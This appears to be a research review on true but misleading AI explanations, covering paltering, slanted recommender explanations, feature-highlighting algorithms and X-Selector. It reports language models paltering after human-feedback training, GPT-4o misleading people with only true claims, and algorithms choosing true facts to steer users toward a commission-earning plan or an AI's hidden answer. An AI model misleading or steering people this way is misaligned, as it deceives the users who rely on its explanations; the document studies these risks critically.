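A speaker lies only if they make a statement they believe to be false, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*. None of the explanations for the two plans contains such a statement. The user is misled by what they infer from an explanation, and the philosopher Paul Grice proposed an account of why people make these inferences.

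Grice observed that conversation is usually cooperative. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* explains, he derived several maxims from this, including "Be relevant" and a requirement to be as informative as the conversation needs. Listeners assume that speakers follow these maxims and read extra meaning into their words, which Grice called implicature. If a friend answers "Why plan A?" with "It covers your doctor", this is relevant only if the doctor counts in A's favour, so the listener concludes that plan B doesn't cover the doctor. If the friend lists B's advantages and never mentions the medicine, the listener concludes that there is nothing about it worth mentioning.

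*Liar!* (Webber, 2013) defines misleading as asserting something in order to convey a false implicature. By this definition, a developer who never thought about implicatures has misled nobody, even if the explanation causes the same bad choice. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true and hides that fact. Webber points out that a speaker can bullshit through implicature while asserting only truths.

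That nearly describes many automatic explanations. The developer has checked that plan A covers the doctor, but not that this distinguishes plan A from the other plans, as the word "because" implies. Someone who hasn't noticed this problem is merely careless, but someone who has noticed it and still presents the sentence as a reason to choose plan A fits Webber's description. Webber argues that people should condemn this as strongly as deliberate misleading.

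Researchers who study negotiation call the deliberate version paltering. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2014) defines it as the active use of truthful statements to convey a mistaken impression. It differs from keeping quiet about a drawback because the palterer says something to create the false belief.

In one experiment, 261 people imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start in the past year. When a buyer asked whether it had ever had problems, some participants could either admit the problem or falsely deny it. The others could either admit it or palter, which means to mislead with true statements, by replying that the car drove smoothly and had started in freezing weather the week before. Both deceptive answers raised the chance of a sale, and of a $1 bonus, from 30% to 60%. Of those who could lie, 56% did, compared with 73% of those who could palter.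 In a second version, lying raised the chance of a sale to 90% and paltering still only to 60%, yet participants paltered more often (61%) than they lied (48%).

Paltering also worked in a simulated property sale, where some buyers were told to dodge a question about their plans with a true statement. Of their sellers, 84% ended up with a false belief about those plans, compared with 46% of sellers whose buyers were told to be honest. Many of the buyers told to be honest lied or paltered anyway. The buyers told to palter made 24% more profit. In another study, people who imagined discovering that a buyer had paltered to them rated the answer about as unethical as a lie. On a 7-point scale, where higher meant more unethical, paltering scored 4.3, lying 4.6 and an honest answer 3.2. Outside observers judged paltering more leniently than lying.

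People who palter, or mislead with true statements, judge the practice even more leniently. In a survey of 65 executives, 80% said they considered themselves honest when they paltered. A designer may likewise judge an explanation by whether each statement is true, even though the user cares about the impression it leaves.

Francesca Gino, one of the paper's five authors, has had other papers retracted over concerns about their data. Three of her four co-authors report that she took no part in collecting this paper's data except for one pilot study, and the fourth doesn't know, according to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page about the published version. The survey of executives was a pilot, so it deserves more caution than the experiments.

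Language models can palter too. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) finds that training models on human feedback makes them palter more often and more harmfully, and that prompting them to reason step by step also increases paltering. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), GPT-4o still misled people when instructed to make only true claims. Fact-checkers can't catch such text by checking each claim separately, because each claim is true.

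### Has a truthful designer done enough?

A designer might reply that the explanation was true, the plan documents were available, and the user could have looked up the medicine. The philosopher Jonathan Adler finds a principle in Kant that supports this kind of reply, according to a review of *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. On this view, people are rational and responsible for their own inferences, so a liar is fully responsible for the listener's false belief, but someone who misleads is only partly responsible.

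Jennifer Saul, who wrote the book under review, answers by comparing two mugging victims. One keeps to safe streets, while the other walks through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet on show. The second is reckless, but the mugger is no less guilty. The reviewer doubts the comparison, because a reckless victim doesn't have to do anything to get mugged, while a misled listener has to form the false belief. Webber's answer to that doubt is that conversation obliges people to assume the other person is cooperating, so the inference isn't really optional. A user who refused to draw any conclusions from a stated reason would have no use for it.

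Philosophers disagree about whether misleading someone is better or worse than lying to them. Saul (2012) argues in *Just go ahead and lie* that misleading is no better, other things being equal. Rees (2014) thinks in *Better lie!* that it is generally worse, because it exploits the listener's willingness to work out what the speaker means. Leth (2022) sees no good reason to draw the distinction in *Lying and Misleading in Context*.

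Webber considers lying worse than misleading, and his argument gives the designer a better defence than Adler's does. If someone has misled you but never lied, you can still get the truth by asking them a direct question, or by asking whether there are other relevant facts. If they have lied, you can't trust their answers either. This argument favours a truthful recommendation system that can answer follow-up questions. The user could ask, "Is anything about plan B worse?" and learn about the medicine. But a fixed line of text on a comparison site can't answer questions, and a user who thinks they have the main reason may see no need to ask.

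Another problem with the defence is that people ask for a reason so that they don't have to check everything. A user can easily check the eight figures for two plans with four features each, but thirty plans with twenty features each have six hundred, and a user who had checked them all would hardly need a recommendation. A designer who offers a reason is telling users where to look, and so can't blame them for not looking elsewhere.

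Asher and colleagues offer a way to decide what the reason should contain. They argue that people ask "why?" when something conflicts with what they expected, and that an adequate explanation resolves the conflict. Here, the user can see that plan B's premium is $600 lower and wonders why the system recommends A. The explanation therefore has to give an advantage of plan A worth more than $600, and the medicine is the only one.

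Such a duty has limits, because listing every feature would make the one that matters hard to find, and even a legal duty to give the real reasons can leave people poorly informed. US credit rules require lenders to give every principal reason, but Barocas and colleagues note that a lender may write "length of residence" without saying that it was too short. They also point out that choosing a useful reason requires knowledge of the person's life, which may be intrusive to collect, and gives the company power over the person. A lender could explain how to qualify for the interest rate that earns it the most, and the applicant might never learn that a lower rate was possible.

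The insurance system has the same problem, because it can't determine that the medicine's cost decides which plan is better unless the user reveals a prescription, and some users won't want to tell a broker about their health. Without that information, the system can still add, "We haven't counted the cost of any medicines you take, so compare those first." With it, the system should mention any drawback large enough to reverse the choice. The $1,500 for the medicine under Plan B is large enough, whereas Plan A is still the better plan after the user pays the extra $600 in premium. If a designer leaves out the $1,500 because the user could look it up, the user has to do the work that the explanation was supposed to save.

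## What have experiments found about true but slanted explanations?

To test whether a slanted explanation changes people's choices, researchers have to vary only the reasons, keeping the options and the recommendation the same. They also need to know which option is better for each person if they want to test whether the explanation makes choices worse. That is easy with two invented insurance plans but hard with films or hotels, so several experiments give clear evidence that choices changed but much less clear evidence that people ended up worse off. The explanations also varied in accuracy, and some that look accurate contain claims that nobody checked.

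### Picking the good points or the bad ones

*Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias* (Balog, Radlinski and Petrov, 2023) reports the experiment closest to the insurance example. The researchers asked 129 people in the US which of 400 films they had seen and how much they had liked them, then used three standard algorithms to rank the films each person hadn't seen. Each person made 12 choices among three unseen films, one each from the top, middle and bottom thirds of their ranking. The researchers could therefore predict which film would suit the person best in every choice.

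The explanations were short opinions that crowd workers had picked out of customer reviews, such as "full of action" or "predictable". A balanced explanation gave two good points and two bad ones. In eight of the 12 choices, one film, chosen at random, got a slanted explanation, with at least three of its four points on the same side. People also saw each film's title, poster and synopsis.

When all three explanations were balanced, people picked the predicted best film 40% of the time. This is how often they picked it when one of the three films had a slanted explanation:

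| Film with the slanted explanation | Slanted in its favour | Slanted against it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Predicted best | 49% | 37% |
| Predicted middle | 37% | 41% |
| Predicted worst | 36% | 50% |

Explanations that praised the best film or criticised one of the others raised the best film's share to about 47% on average, and explanations slanted the other way lowered it to about 37%. A one-sided explanation can therefore help people when it favours the right option, but a shop that always praises what it recommends will hurt customers when the recommendation is bad. The harm in this experiment was only about three percentage points compared with balanced explanations, and each figure in the table has a margin of error of eight or nine points.

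The slant had a clearer effect on how often people chose the slanted film itself. People chose the predicted worst film 38% of the time when its explanation was mostly or entirely positive and 21% of the time when it was mostly or entirely negative. For the middle film the figures were 42% and 30%, and for the best film 49% and 37%. Balog and colleagues also report that praise raised the worst film's share by almost 19%, a relative increase from 32% with balanced explanations to 38%.

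It is less certain that anyone chose badly. Without any explanations, people picked the film predicted to be best for them 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random picking, so the prediction captured only part of their taste. Someone who chose the lowest-ranked film after reading that it was suspenseful may have chosen well, but nobody watched the films, so this couldn't be checked. Balanced explanations also made the lowest-ranked film slightly more popular than the middle one, which the researchers couldn't explain.

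The format mattered too. Half of the slanted explanations were lists with thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons, and the other half made the same points in fluent prose written by a language model. Bad points in a list lowered the middle film's share from 28% to 19%, but bad points in prose seemed to raise it to 40%. That increase is probably partly noise, though Balog and colleagues suggest that prose makes the balance of opinion harder to see.

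These explanations were true only in the sense that they gave reviewers' actual opinions, lightly edited. An opinion such as "a bad remake" can't be true or false in the way that a premium can. Every film left in the pool had at least four good points and four bad ones, so the researchers could slant any explanation in either direction without making anything up. Explanations of most insurance plans could be slanted in the same way, as in the earlier list of plan B's advantages, which left out the medicine.

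### Wording the same fact differently

Giannouris and colleagues found that language models writing for an institution slanted their summaries mainly through order and wording, but didn't test how this affected readers' choices. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) tested whether explanations could steer people toward sustainable choices, a goal most people would approve of. They asked 529 people what they wanted in an instant coffee or a Vienna hotel, then offered each person four products that matched those wishes about equally well. Two of the four had an environmental advantage, either greener packaging for the coffees or an official certificate for the hotels. The researchers hid prices, ratings and real brand names.

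A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote two sentences about each product. One group read only how the products matched their wishes. The other three groups also read about the environmental advantage of the two greener products, which carried a badge as well. Depending on the group, the text stated the advantage plainly, described its benefits ("you also help reduce landfill waste") or described it as a reason other customers had chosen the product.

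| What the explanation added | Chose a greener product |
|---|---:|
| Nothing about the environment | 51% |
| A plain statement of the advantage | 54% |
| The advantage as a benefit | 69% |
| The advantage as other customers' reason | 67% |

The plain statement did not significantly change people's choices, while describing the same advantage as a benefit more than doubled the odds of a greener choice. The results were similar for coffee and hotels. People who read about benefits also found the choice easier, by 0.84 points on a seven-point scale, and were just as satisfied with it. The plain statement still raised people's ratings of how much the explanations helped them choose by about half a point. A designer who tested these texts with a questionnaire would have missed the difference in how they affected choices.

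A second language model compared all 790 explanations that mentioned the environment with the product data and classified 99.2% of them as supported. But this check covered only the packaging or certificate. The writing model had instructions to describe what similar customers had actually done, but the data it received listed only the user's wishes and the product's features. The brands on the screen were also fictional, so there was no evidence for a sentence such as "Many guests booking in this area have also chosen this hotel". The 67% is therefore not a result about true explanations.

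The benefit wording is a better test because the advantage was real. But one example that Halimeh and colleagues print says a hotel's certificate means it is "helping preserve the planet for generations to come", which is more than a certificate can show. Some of the 15-point gap between the plain and benefit wordings may come from this kind of exaggeration.

These results do not show that the wording harmed anyone. The greener products matched people's wishes as well as the others did, and people who care about the environment may have been glad of the reminder. The options were also nearly equal, which is when a small push can have the most effect, whereas the two insurance plans are $1,000 apart. The choices were hypothetical, and a pilot study suggested that the text would have had a much weaker effect without the badge. The experiment does show that checking facts and checking for slant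 are separate tasks, because the plain and benefit wordings started from the same verified fact.

### Reasons that match or contradict what the user believes

Readers also bring their own ideas about which features matter. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, tested what happens when an explanation matches those ideas. Their 167 participants first made decisions alone, from which the researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each criterion. In the main part, participants decided on 50 cases, saw the AI's prediction with an explanation each time, and then decided again. The predictions were always the AI's own, but the researchers changed the criteria in the explanation:

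weights shown = α × the user's weights + (1 − α) × the AI's weights

The explanation gives the AI's criteria at α = 0 and presents the user's criteria as the AI's at α = 1. Each participant saw ten cases at each of five levels of α, without knowing that anything had changed.

The three tasks were to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether someone would want a second date, and whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the income and dating tasks, participants agreed with the AI significantly more often once α reached 0.75, and in the dating task α = 0.25 already had an effect. In the reoffending task, their agreement didn't change significantly, but they reported more trust and satisfaction. Yang and colleagues found that matching the explanations to users made participants more uniform in how susceptible they were.

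The researchers changed the weights but not the facts of any case, so an explanation could be right about the person while being wrong about the AI. In the terms used here, it could be accurate, but it was unfaithful whenever α was above zero and the user's criteria differed from the AI's. The experiment is therefore evidence about slanted explanations that are true of the person but not of the AI. A system could also slant an explanation without saying anything false, by choosing from the features that really drove its score the one that the user already believes in. The experiment makes it plausible that this would also raise agreement, but doesn't test it.

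The extra agreement helps when the AI is right, but it comes from the explanation's resemblance to the user's own thinking, which is no evidence that the prediction is correct. When the researchers revealed the changes, 71.8% of responses opposed them for high-stakes decisions and 95.2% called for disclosure. People expected disclosure even in tasks where they found the practice acceptable.

The opposite case, an explanation that contradicts the user, comes from a field experiment that Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) report in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*. It ran in a European public employment service from October 2019 to June 2020. Counsellors there judge each newly unemployed person's risk of staying out of work for a year or more. An AI model rated the risk as low, medium or high, and the counsellors could keep or change its rating. At three job centres,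 79 counsellors saw the rating, the risk score and six features chosen by SHAP, the attribution method described earlier. At three other centres, 77 counsellors saw only the rating and the score. The researchers later checked who had stayed unemployed.

The model tended to link college education to a higher risk of long-term unemployment, while the counsellors tended to lower the rating of people with a degree. The researchers inferred this disagreement from the centres without explanations, then looked at the 5,728 cases that the model had rated as high risk. When college education was not among the six features, counsellors with explanations were about 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those without. When it was among them, the gap was 10.4 points larger, at about 14 points.

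Most of the loss in accuracy occurred where counsellors changed the model's rating. In cases that featured college education, counsellors who saw explanations were about 19 points less accurate than the comparison group when they changed the rating and about 7 points less accurate when they kept it, though the 7-point gap could be due to chance. Counsellors who kept the rating also felt more confident after seeing the explanation, by about 0.17 points on a five-point scale. Wan and colleagues think the disputed feature drew attention away from the other five and from the rest of the file, but they didn't measure attention, so this is a guess. The explanation may also have affected which ratings counsellors changed, which makes the 19-point and 7-point gaps hard to compare.

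This is the strongest evidence of harm from true explanations, because professionals made real assessments and the researchers knew how the cases turned out. The explanations were accurate, because the features came from the person's record, and faithful, as far as SHAP can be trusted to report what moved the model's score. Nobody slanted them on purpose, but they gave the counsellors a true reason that looked like a mistake and did not explain why the model might link a degree to a longer search for work.

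Randomising six centres is a weak basis for a general claim, though. The extra 10.4 points could reflect a chance difference in how well the two sets of centres judged graduates. A general difference in skill would not explain them, since each set handled cases with and without college education on the list. Wan and colleagues also point out that a clash could improve decisions in other settings, if people have relevant information that the model lacks.

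### Making a model look fair or unfair

People may also overrule an AI because its reasons seem unfair. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a paper on gender bias in predictive text, describes an experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues in which people guessed someone's occupation from a short biography with help from an AI's suggestion. The explanation highlighted either words related to gender or words related to the occupation. Participants who saw gender words highlighted thought the AI less fair and disagreed with its suggestions more often, which countered gender stereotypes. Overruling the AI doesn't necessarily make decisions more accurate, because people may also reject correct suggestions.

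Both explanations were true in the sense that all the highlighted words appeared in the biographies. But the occupation words had the opposite effect. They looked like relevant reasons, which made the AI's biased suggestions easier to accept, and people who saw them followed stereotypes more closely in their decisions than people working without an AI.

*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) reports a similar response among people who played a lender. When explanations revealed that the AI had penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override the recommendation that would have earned the most profit. When their own bonuses depended on repayment, they still asked for the AI's predictions but avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations were framed as purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden. Overriding the AI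 reduced profit, but someone who cares about discrimination may think the loss worthwhile, so we can't judge from profit alone whether the explanation led to a worse choice.

The right detail can expose a discriminatory model, but a mass of other details can hide the discrimination. To test this, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a deliberately unfair model. It predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam, the qualifying exam for American lawyers, and that everyone else will pass. Because most candidates in the data passed, the model is right 93.7% of the time, though predicting that everyone will pass would be right 94.8% of the time.

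The researchers asked 83 people to judge whether each of eight candidates would pass. Everyone saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note on who had developed the model. A second group also saw figures on the model's accuracy. A third group saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates with their actual exam results.

The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. Following the model accounted for 89.3% of the third group's mistakes, compared with 75.3% of the others'. This second difference adds little to the first, because the share would tend to rise whenever people agreed with the model more. The third group also reported more trust in the model than the first group did, and was more satisfied with the explanations than either of the other groups.

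The results on fairness were weaker. People with the shortest explanation rated the model's treatment of race at 3.9 out of 7, and the other two groups rated it at 4.8. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and overall ethics didn't differ significantly. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people with the shortest explanation raised a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out the model's rule.

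Correll and colleagues describe every part of these explanations as correct but unhelpful. Together, the parts left a false impression, because a screen full of exam scores and grades suggests that the model uses them. The researchers also left out the measures that would have revealed the model's reliance on race and gender. This fits Rogers and colleagues' definition of paltering, although the researchers did it for an experiment. The study can't show how much of the effect came from the amount of detail, because the third group got two additions at once. The accuracy figures were associated with higher ratings for racial fairness, but only the fullest explanation significantly raised agreement.

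### How false explanations compare

Only some results from experiments with false explanations apply to true ones, though these experiments are often cited as warnings about explanations in general. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) had 160 people sort photographs of buildings into Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. A quarter worked alone, a quarter saw an AI's answer, and the rest saw the answer with either a correct or a wrong explanation. The AI's answer was always right, but the wrong explanations cited features of another style. Afterwards, everyone sorted six more buildings without help and described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions.

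| Help in the main task | Correct, main task | Correct, later and alone | Score for descriptions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI's answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

People who had read wrong explanations later described the styles worse than people who had seen only the AI's answers, a gap that would arise by chance a little under 5% of the time. They also sorted the later buildings less accurately than people who had read correct explanations, but the evidence for this was weaker, since a gap of that size would arise by chance 8.5% of the time. They were not significantly less accurate than the answers-only group in either sorting task. The damage to later reasoning is therefore real but modest, and the gap between wrong and correct explanations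 is partly due to how much the correct ones taught.

Other false explanations accompany advice that is also false. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems and can amplify belief in misinformation*, Danry and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 people judge news headlines with the help of AI. Deceptive explanations persuaded people more than honest ones did, and they strengthened belief in false headlines more than a label that wrongly called the headline true without explaining why. People were less convinced when the stated reason didn't logically support the conclusion.

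Two of these findings probably carry over to true explanations. People remember reasons as well as answers, so a true but irrelevant reason could also affect later choices. A reason can make bad advice more persuasive, and a true one, such as "Plan B has the lower premium," could do the same. Neither experiment measured how strong these effects would be without false statements.

The finding about logic applies only partly to true but slanted explanations. Readers can discount a reason that plainly doesn't support the advice, but "Plan A covers your doctor" does seem to support plan A until the user learns that plan B does too. True explanations don't contain the kind of errors that Spitzer and colleagues planted, which can teach someone that a feature of Art Nouveau belongs to Art Deco. A true but irrelevant explanation can at most teach them that a feature matters when it doesn't.

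Participants in the building experiment could open a description of each style and compare it with the AI's explanation. This check would expose a false explanation, but it would confirm one that was true and slanted, so detecting slant requires a different check.

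## How can an algorithm choose which features to show?

With two plans and four features, a designer can work out by hand which feature decides the choice. But a site that compares hundreds of plans for thousands of users needs an algorithm to pick the features, and the algorithm has to predict what a reader will conclude from them. Guo and Spiess (2026) model this problem mathematically in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*. Their algorithm only chooses which facts about a case to show a person, who then decides without a recommendation.

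They see two advantages in this. The person can combine the facts with things the algorithm doesn't know, and can check each fact against the record. Even if a language model picks the features, the values come straight from the data, whereas a summary written by the same model might contain errors.

### The model, step by step

A case is a list of d features, x = (x₁, …, x_d). The algorithm has all of them but can show at most k.

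1. The designer fixes a policy σ, a rule that assigns every possible case x a set of features to show, I = σ(x), with at most k members.
2. The reader sees which features are in I, and their values x_I.
3. The reader estimates the features that the algorithm left out. Every reader knows how common each combination of features is in general.
4. The reader takes the action with the lowest expected loss, given those estimates. The actual loss, ℓ(a, x), depends on the action a and the true case x.

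Readers differ only in step 3. A naive reader updates on the values shown, while a sophisticated reader also knows the policy and asks which cases would have led it to show these features:

Naive: P(X | X_I = x_I)

Sophisticated: P(X | X_I = x_I, σ(X) = I)

The designer wants the policy with the lowest expected loss, averaged over all the cases that might come up:

R(σ) = E[ ℓ(a(I, X_I), X) ]

Here a(I, X_I) is the action the reader takes after seeing the features in I. The designer and the reader have the same loss function.

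The loss can measure anything. Suppose it is the money lost by picking the wrong insurance plan. If a naive reader knows only the two premiums and there is room for one more feature, the best explanation policy is to show the medicine, because the right choice depends on it. Guo and Spiess mostly use squared error instead. The reader guesses the value of every feature, and the loss is the sum of the squared differences between the guesses and the true values. This rewards an accurate picture of the whole case, which is a sensible goal if the designer doesn't know what the reader will use it for.

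### A true feature that makes the estimate worse

More information can hurt a naive reader, as in Guo and Spiess's smallest example, retold here with invented insurance details. A plan may pay claims slowly, have a small network of doctors, or have neither problem, but it never has both. These three cases are equally likely, and the plan in question has neither problem.

A reader who sees no features gives each problem a probability of 1/3. The squared error is (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 2/9, or about 0.22. If the algorithm shows that the plan pays claims quickly, this rules out one of the three cases, and the reader raises the probability of a small network to 1/2. The error rises to 0² + (1/2)² = 1/4, or 0.25. The fact is true and favourable, but it makes the reader's overall estimate of the plan worse, so an algorithm that can show only one feature does better to show none.

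Whether this harms the reader depends on the decision. Someone who would reject any plan with more than a 40% chance of a small network now rejects a plan that has no problems. But someone who only cares whether the plan has any problem is better off, because the probability they assign to that fell from 2/3 to 1/2.

A good one-feature policy therefore shows the problem if the plan has one and otherwise shows nothing. Its average loss over the three cases is 2/27 (0.074), compared with 1/12 (0.083) for a policy that always shows a feature. A sophisticated reader who knows the first policy is in use has no loss, because they can infer that the plan has neither problem when no feature is shown.

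### Readers who learn from the selection

Designing a policy only for sophisticated readers can produce very poor results, even though they do at least as well on average as naive readers under any given policy.

Suppose one feature is worth 0 or 1 and another 0 or 9, with all four combinations equally likely, and the algorithm can show only one of them. Its policy is to show the first feature if the two values add up to an odd number, and the second if the sum is even. A sophisticated reader who sees that the first feature is 1 knows the second must be 0, because if it were 9 the sum would be even and the policy would have shown the second feature instead. This reader can work out both values in the other three cases too. A naive reader who sees the same 1 guesses 4.5 for the second feature, and this reader's average squared loss across the four cases is 10.25. Always showing the second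 feature would reduce that loss to 0.25. With a larger odd number B in place of 9, the difference between the two policies is (B² − 1)/8, which grows without limit as B increases.

The opposite mistake, using a policy designed for naive readers when the reader is sophisticated, is safer. The sophisticated reader can learn arbitrarily less than they could have from a better policy, but they still do no worse than a naive reader would.

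Designing for sophisticated readers is also computationally hard. These readers infer from a message that their case is one of those in which the policy shows that message. A policy therefore sorts all possible cases into groups, and the value of adding a case to a group depends on the other cases in it. Guo and Spiess prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. This holds even if every feature is binary and the algorithm can show just one. The proof converts a known hard problem, splitting points into two clusters that are as tight as possible, into a highlighting problem.

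A naive reader interprets a message the same way whatever the policy does in other cases, so the algorithm can take each case separately. It tries every set of up to k features, calculates what the reader would conclude from each, and keeps the best set. This takes polynomial time if k is fixed, but k has to be small in practice. With 43 features, there are 13,288 sets of up to three and about 1.9 billion sets of exactly ten.

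Naive readers exist. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke found that a substantial fraction of participants in experiments considered only the information in front of them. The model leaves out readers who draw conclusions from the selection but are wrong about the rule, such as the user who switched to plan B after reading "Plan A covers your doctor", assuming the system would have named any bigger advantage. A sophisticated reading helps only if the reader knows the real policy, so a site should use a simple policy and state it on the screen.

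### Adding one feature at a time

When there are too many sets to try, Guo and Spiess use a greedy algorithm, which builds the set one feature at a time:

1. Start with no features and calculate the loss from the reader's best guess.
2. For each remaining feature, calculate what a naive reader would conclude after seeing it as well, and the loss that would follow in this particular case.
3. Add the feature that lowers the loss most. Repeat until the set has k features or no addition lowers the loss.

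With squared error and independent yes-or-no features, this amounts to showing the most surprising values. A naive reader's guess for a hidden feature is then just the share of cases that have it, pᵢ, so the total loss is the sum of (xᵢ − pᵢ)² over the hidden features. Showing a feature removes its term from the sum, so the algorithm shows the largest term first. Take an invented plan with three features:

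| Feature | Share of plans with it | This plan | Squared surprise | Average over all plans |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Covers ambulances | 95% | No | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Includes dental care | 50% | Yes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Requires referrals | 20% | No | 0.04 | 0.16 |

If there is room for only one feature, the algorithm shows that this plan doesn't cover ambulances. A designer who had to show the same feature for every plan would choose dental care, because it is the hardest to guess on average. A naive reader's average loss across all plans is 0.21 with that fixed choice and 0.10 with the surprise rule. A sophisticated reader's average loss with the surprise rule is 0.07. When the screen shows dental care, this reader can infer that the plan covers ambulances and requires no referrals, because otherwise the algorithm would have shown one of those features instead.

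However, a surprising value may not matter to the decision, because the other plan may have the same value. To get a reason for the choice, the designer has to include the choice in the loss function.

The greedy algorithm can also stop too early. Suppose it may show two features in the example with slow claims and small networks. Showing both would settle the matter, but each one alone makes the estimate worse, so the algorithm shows neither.

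### A simulation with 1,521 homes

Guo and Spiess tried these policies on American Housing Survey records of 1,521 owner-occupied homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. Each record had 44 characteristics, including floor area, building type, heating and the owner's estimate of the home's market value. The algorithm could show any of them except the value. A formula stood in for the reader and filled in whatever the algorithm left out, using the average of every characteristic and the correlations between them. Half of the loss came from errors about the value and half from errors about the other characteristics. The loss is scaled so that showing nothing gives a loss of 1.

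| Characteristics shown | Best fixed list found | Surprise rule | Greedy, chosen for each home |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.929 | 0.392 |
| 3 | 0.575 | 0.632 | 0.249 |
| 10 | 0.385 | 0.460 | 0.160 |
| All 43 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.236 |

With ten characteristics, choosing separately for each home cut the loss by 58% compared with the fixed list. One characteristic chosen for the home did almost as well as ten from the fixed list. The surprise rule did worse than the fixed list at each of these sizes, because it ignores the correlations and how much each characteristic matters. When Guo and Spiess ranked characteristics one at a time, near-duplicates such as floor area, bathrooms, total rooms and bedrooms also filled the top of the fixed list. The better list followed floor area with building type and whether the owner also owned the lot.

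Showing the ten greedily chosen characteristics also worked better than showing all 43. When the algorithm could keep adding characteristics until no more helped, it typically stopped at about 25, with a loss of 0.132. Guo and Spiess explain that characteristics only weakly related to the price can add noise to the reader's estimate.

Another, less encouraging reason is that the greedy algorithm used each home's actual recorded value to measure the loss when choosing which characteristics to show. If a home was worth more than its characteristics suggested, the algorithm could show the ones that pointed to a high price and leave out the rest. A reader with all 43 characteristics had no such guidance. A real site wouldn't have the actual value in advance, so it would have to use a prediction. Where the prediction was wrong, the algorithm would pick true facts that supported the wrong price.

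No people took part in this exercise, and few home buyers know how 44 characteristics correlate. That knowledge affects how well a sophisticated reader does. On artificial homes generated from the formula's assumptions, with three greedily chosen characteristics, a sophisticated reader had a lower loss than a naive one (0.229 against 0.271). On the real homes, the sophisticated reader did slightly worse than the naive one (0.264 against 0.249), probably because real homes don't fit the assumptions exactly.

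### Features that people misjudge

Real readers may also be wrong about what a feature implies, and then the most informative feature can be the worst one to show. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) studies an algorithm that chooses which tests a doctor should run before estimating a patient's risk. In its example, the true weights of three tests are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor believes they are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. Each hidden test adds the square of its true weight to the expected error, and each test shown adds the square of the doctor's mistake about its weight, so showing the first test adds 0.25 and hiding it adds 0.09.

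| Tests shown | Expected squared error |
|---|---:|
| None | 0.1400 |
| All three | 0.2525 |
| Second and third | 0.0925 |

The first test is the most informative, but this doctor overreacts to it so strongly that leaving it out is better. The third test is worth showing because the doctor's mistake about it is small. An algorithm that ignored the doctor's beliefs would show all three tests, which would produce a larger error than showing none.

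That answer can change if the doctor learns. Suppose using a test once is enough to learn its true weight. Showing all three tests leads to a loss of 0.2525 for the first patient and none after that. Showing only the second and third leads to a loss of 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each later patient, because the doctor never learns to read the first test. From the third patient on, showing all three gives the lower total loss. Noti and colleagues prove that the more weight the designer gives to future decisions, the more informative the best set of features becomes. Someone who picks a health plan once a year could need years to make up for the first few mistakes.

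They also ask whether an algorithm that hides a test for the doctor's own good is simplifying the problem or manipulating the doctor, and note that their model does not formally distinguish the two.

### Steering people towards the AI's answer

The line matters more when the designer wants something different from what the reader wants. Suppose the broker earns a commission on plan B and includes it in the loss function. For a reader who knows nothing about either plan, the algorithm will show only that plan B has the lower premium. The method is the same as before and the fact is true, so nothing on the screen reveals that the goal has changed. Guo and Spiess acknowledge that a designer with other goals could deceive people by leaving out the most relevant features. They still think highlighting may work reasonably well when goals only partly align, because the designer can't misstate any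 values.

X-Selector, a system for choosing explanations, has a goal somewhere between the two. Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI*, built it to bring the user's decision as close as possible to the one the AI would make. They first trained a model on earlier participants to predict what a user will decide after seeing a given set of explanations. For each decision, X-Selector runs through every possible set and picks the one that minimises

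| expected user decision − expected AI decision |

X-Selector was tested in a stock-trading game in which people started with three million virtual yen and traded one company's shares for 60 virtual days. Each day, players placed an order on their own, saw an AI's forecast with some explanations, and then placed a final order. X-Selector could show any combination of nine explanations, which gave it 512 sets to compare. Three of the explanations were heat maps of the price chart, and six were sentences generated by GPT-4V that gave reasons to expect a rise, a fall or no change. A second AI calculated how much to trade, and X-Selector chose explanations to steer people towards that amount without showing it to them.

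In the version where the forecasts were right 75% of the time, the 39 players with X-Selector followed the hidden suggestions more closely than earlier players who had seen either all nine explanations or only those for the most likely forecast, and they generally earned more. In the version where the forecasts were right a third of the time, no better than chance, X-Selector didn't bring the 35 players closer to the suggestions, perhaps because they noticed that the AI was unreliable. They still earned less than earlier players who had seen all nine explanations. The full set included arguments against the forecast, which may be why it was more useful when the forecast was poor.

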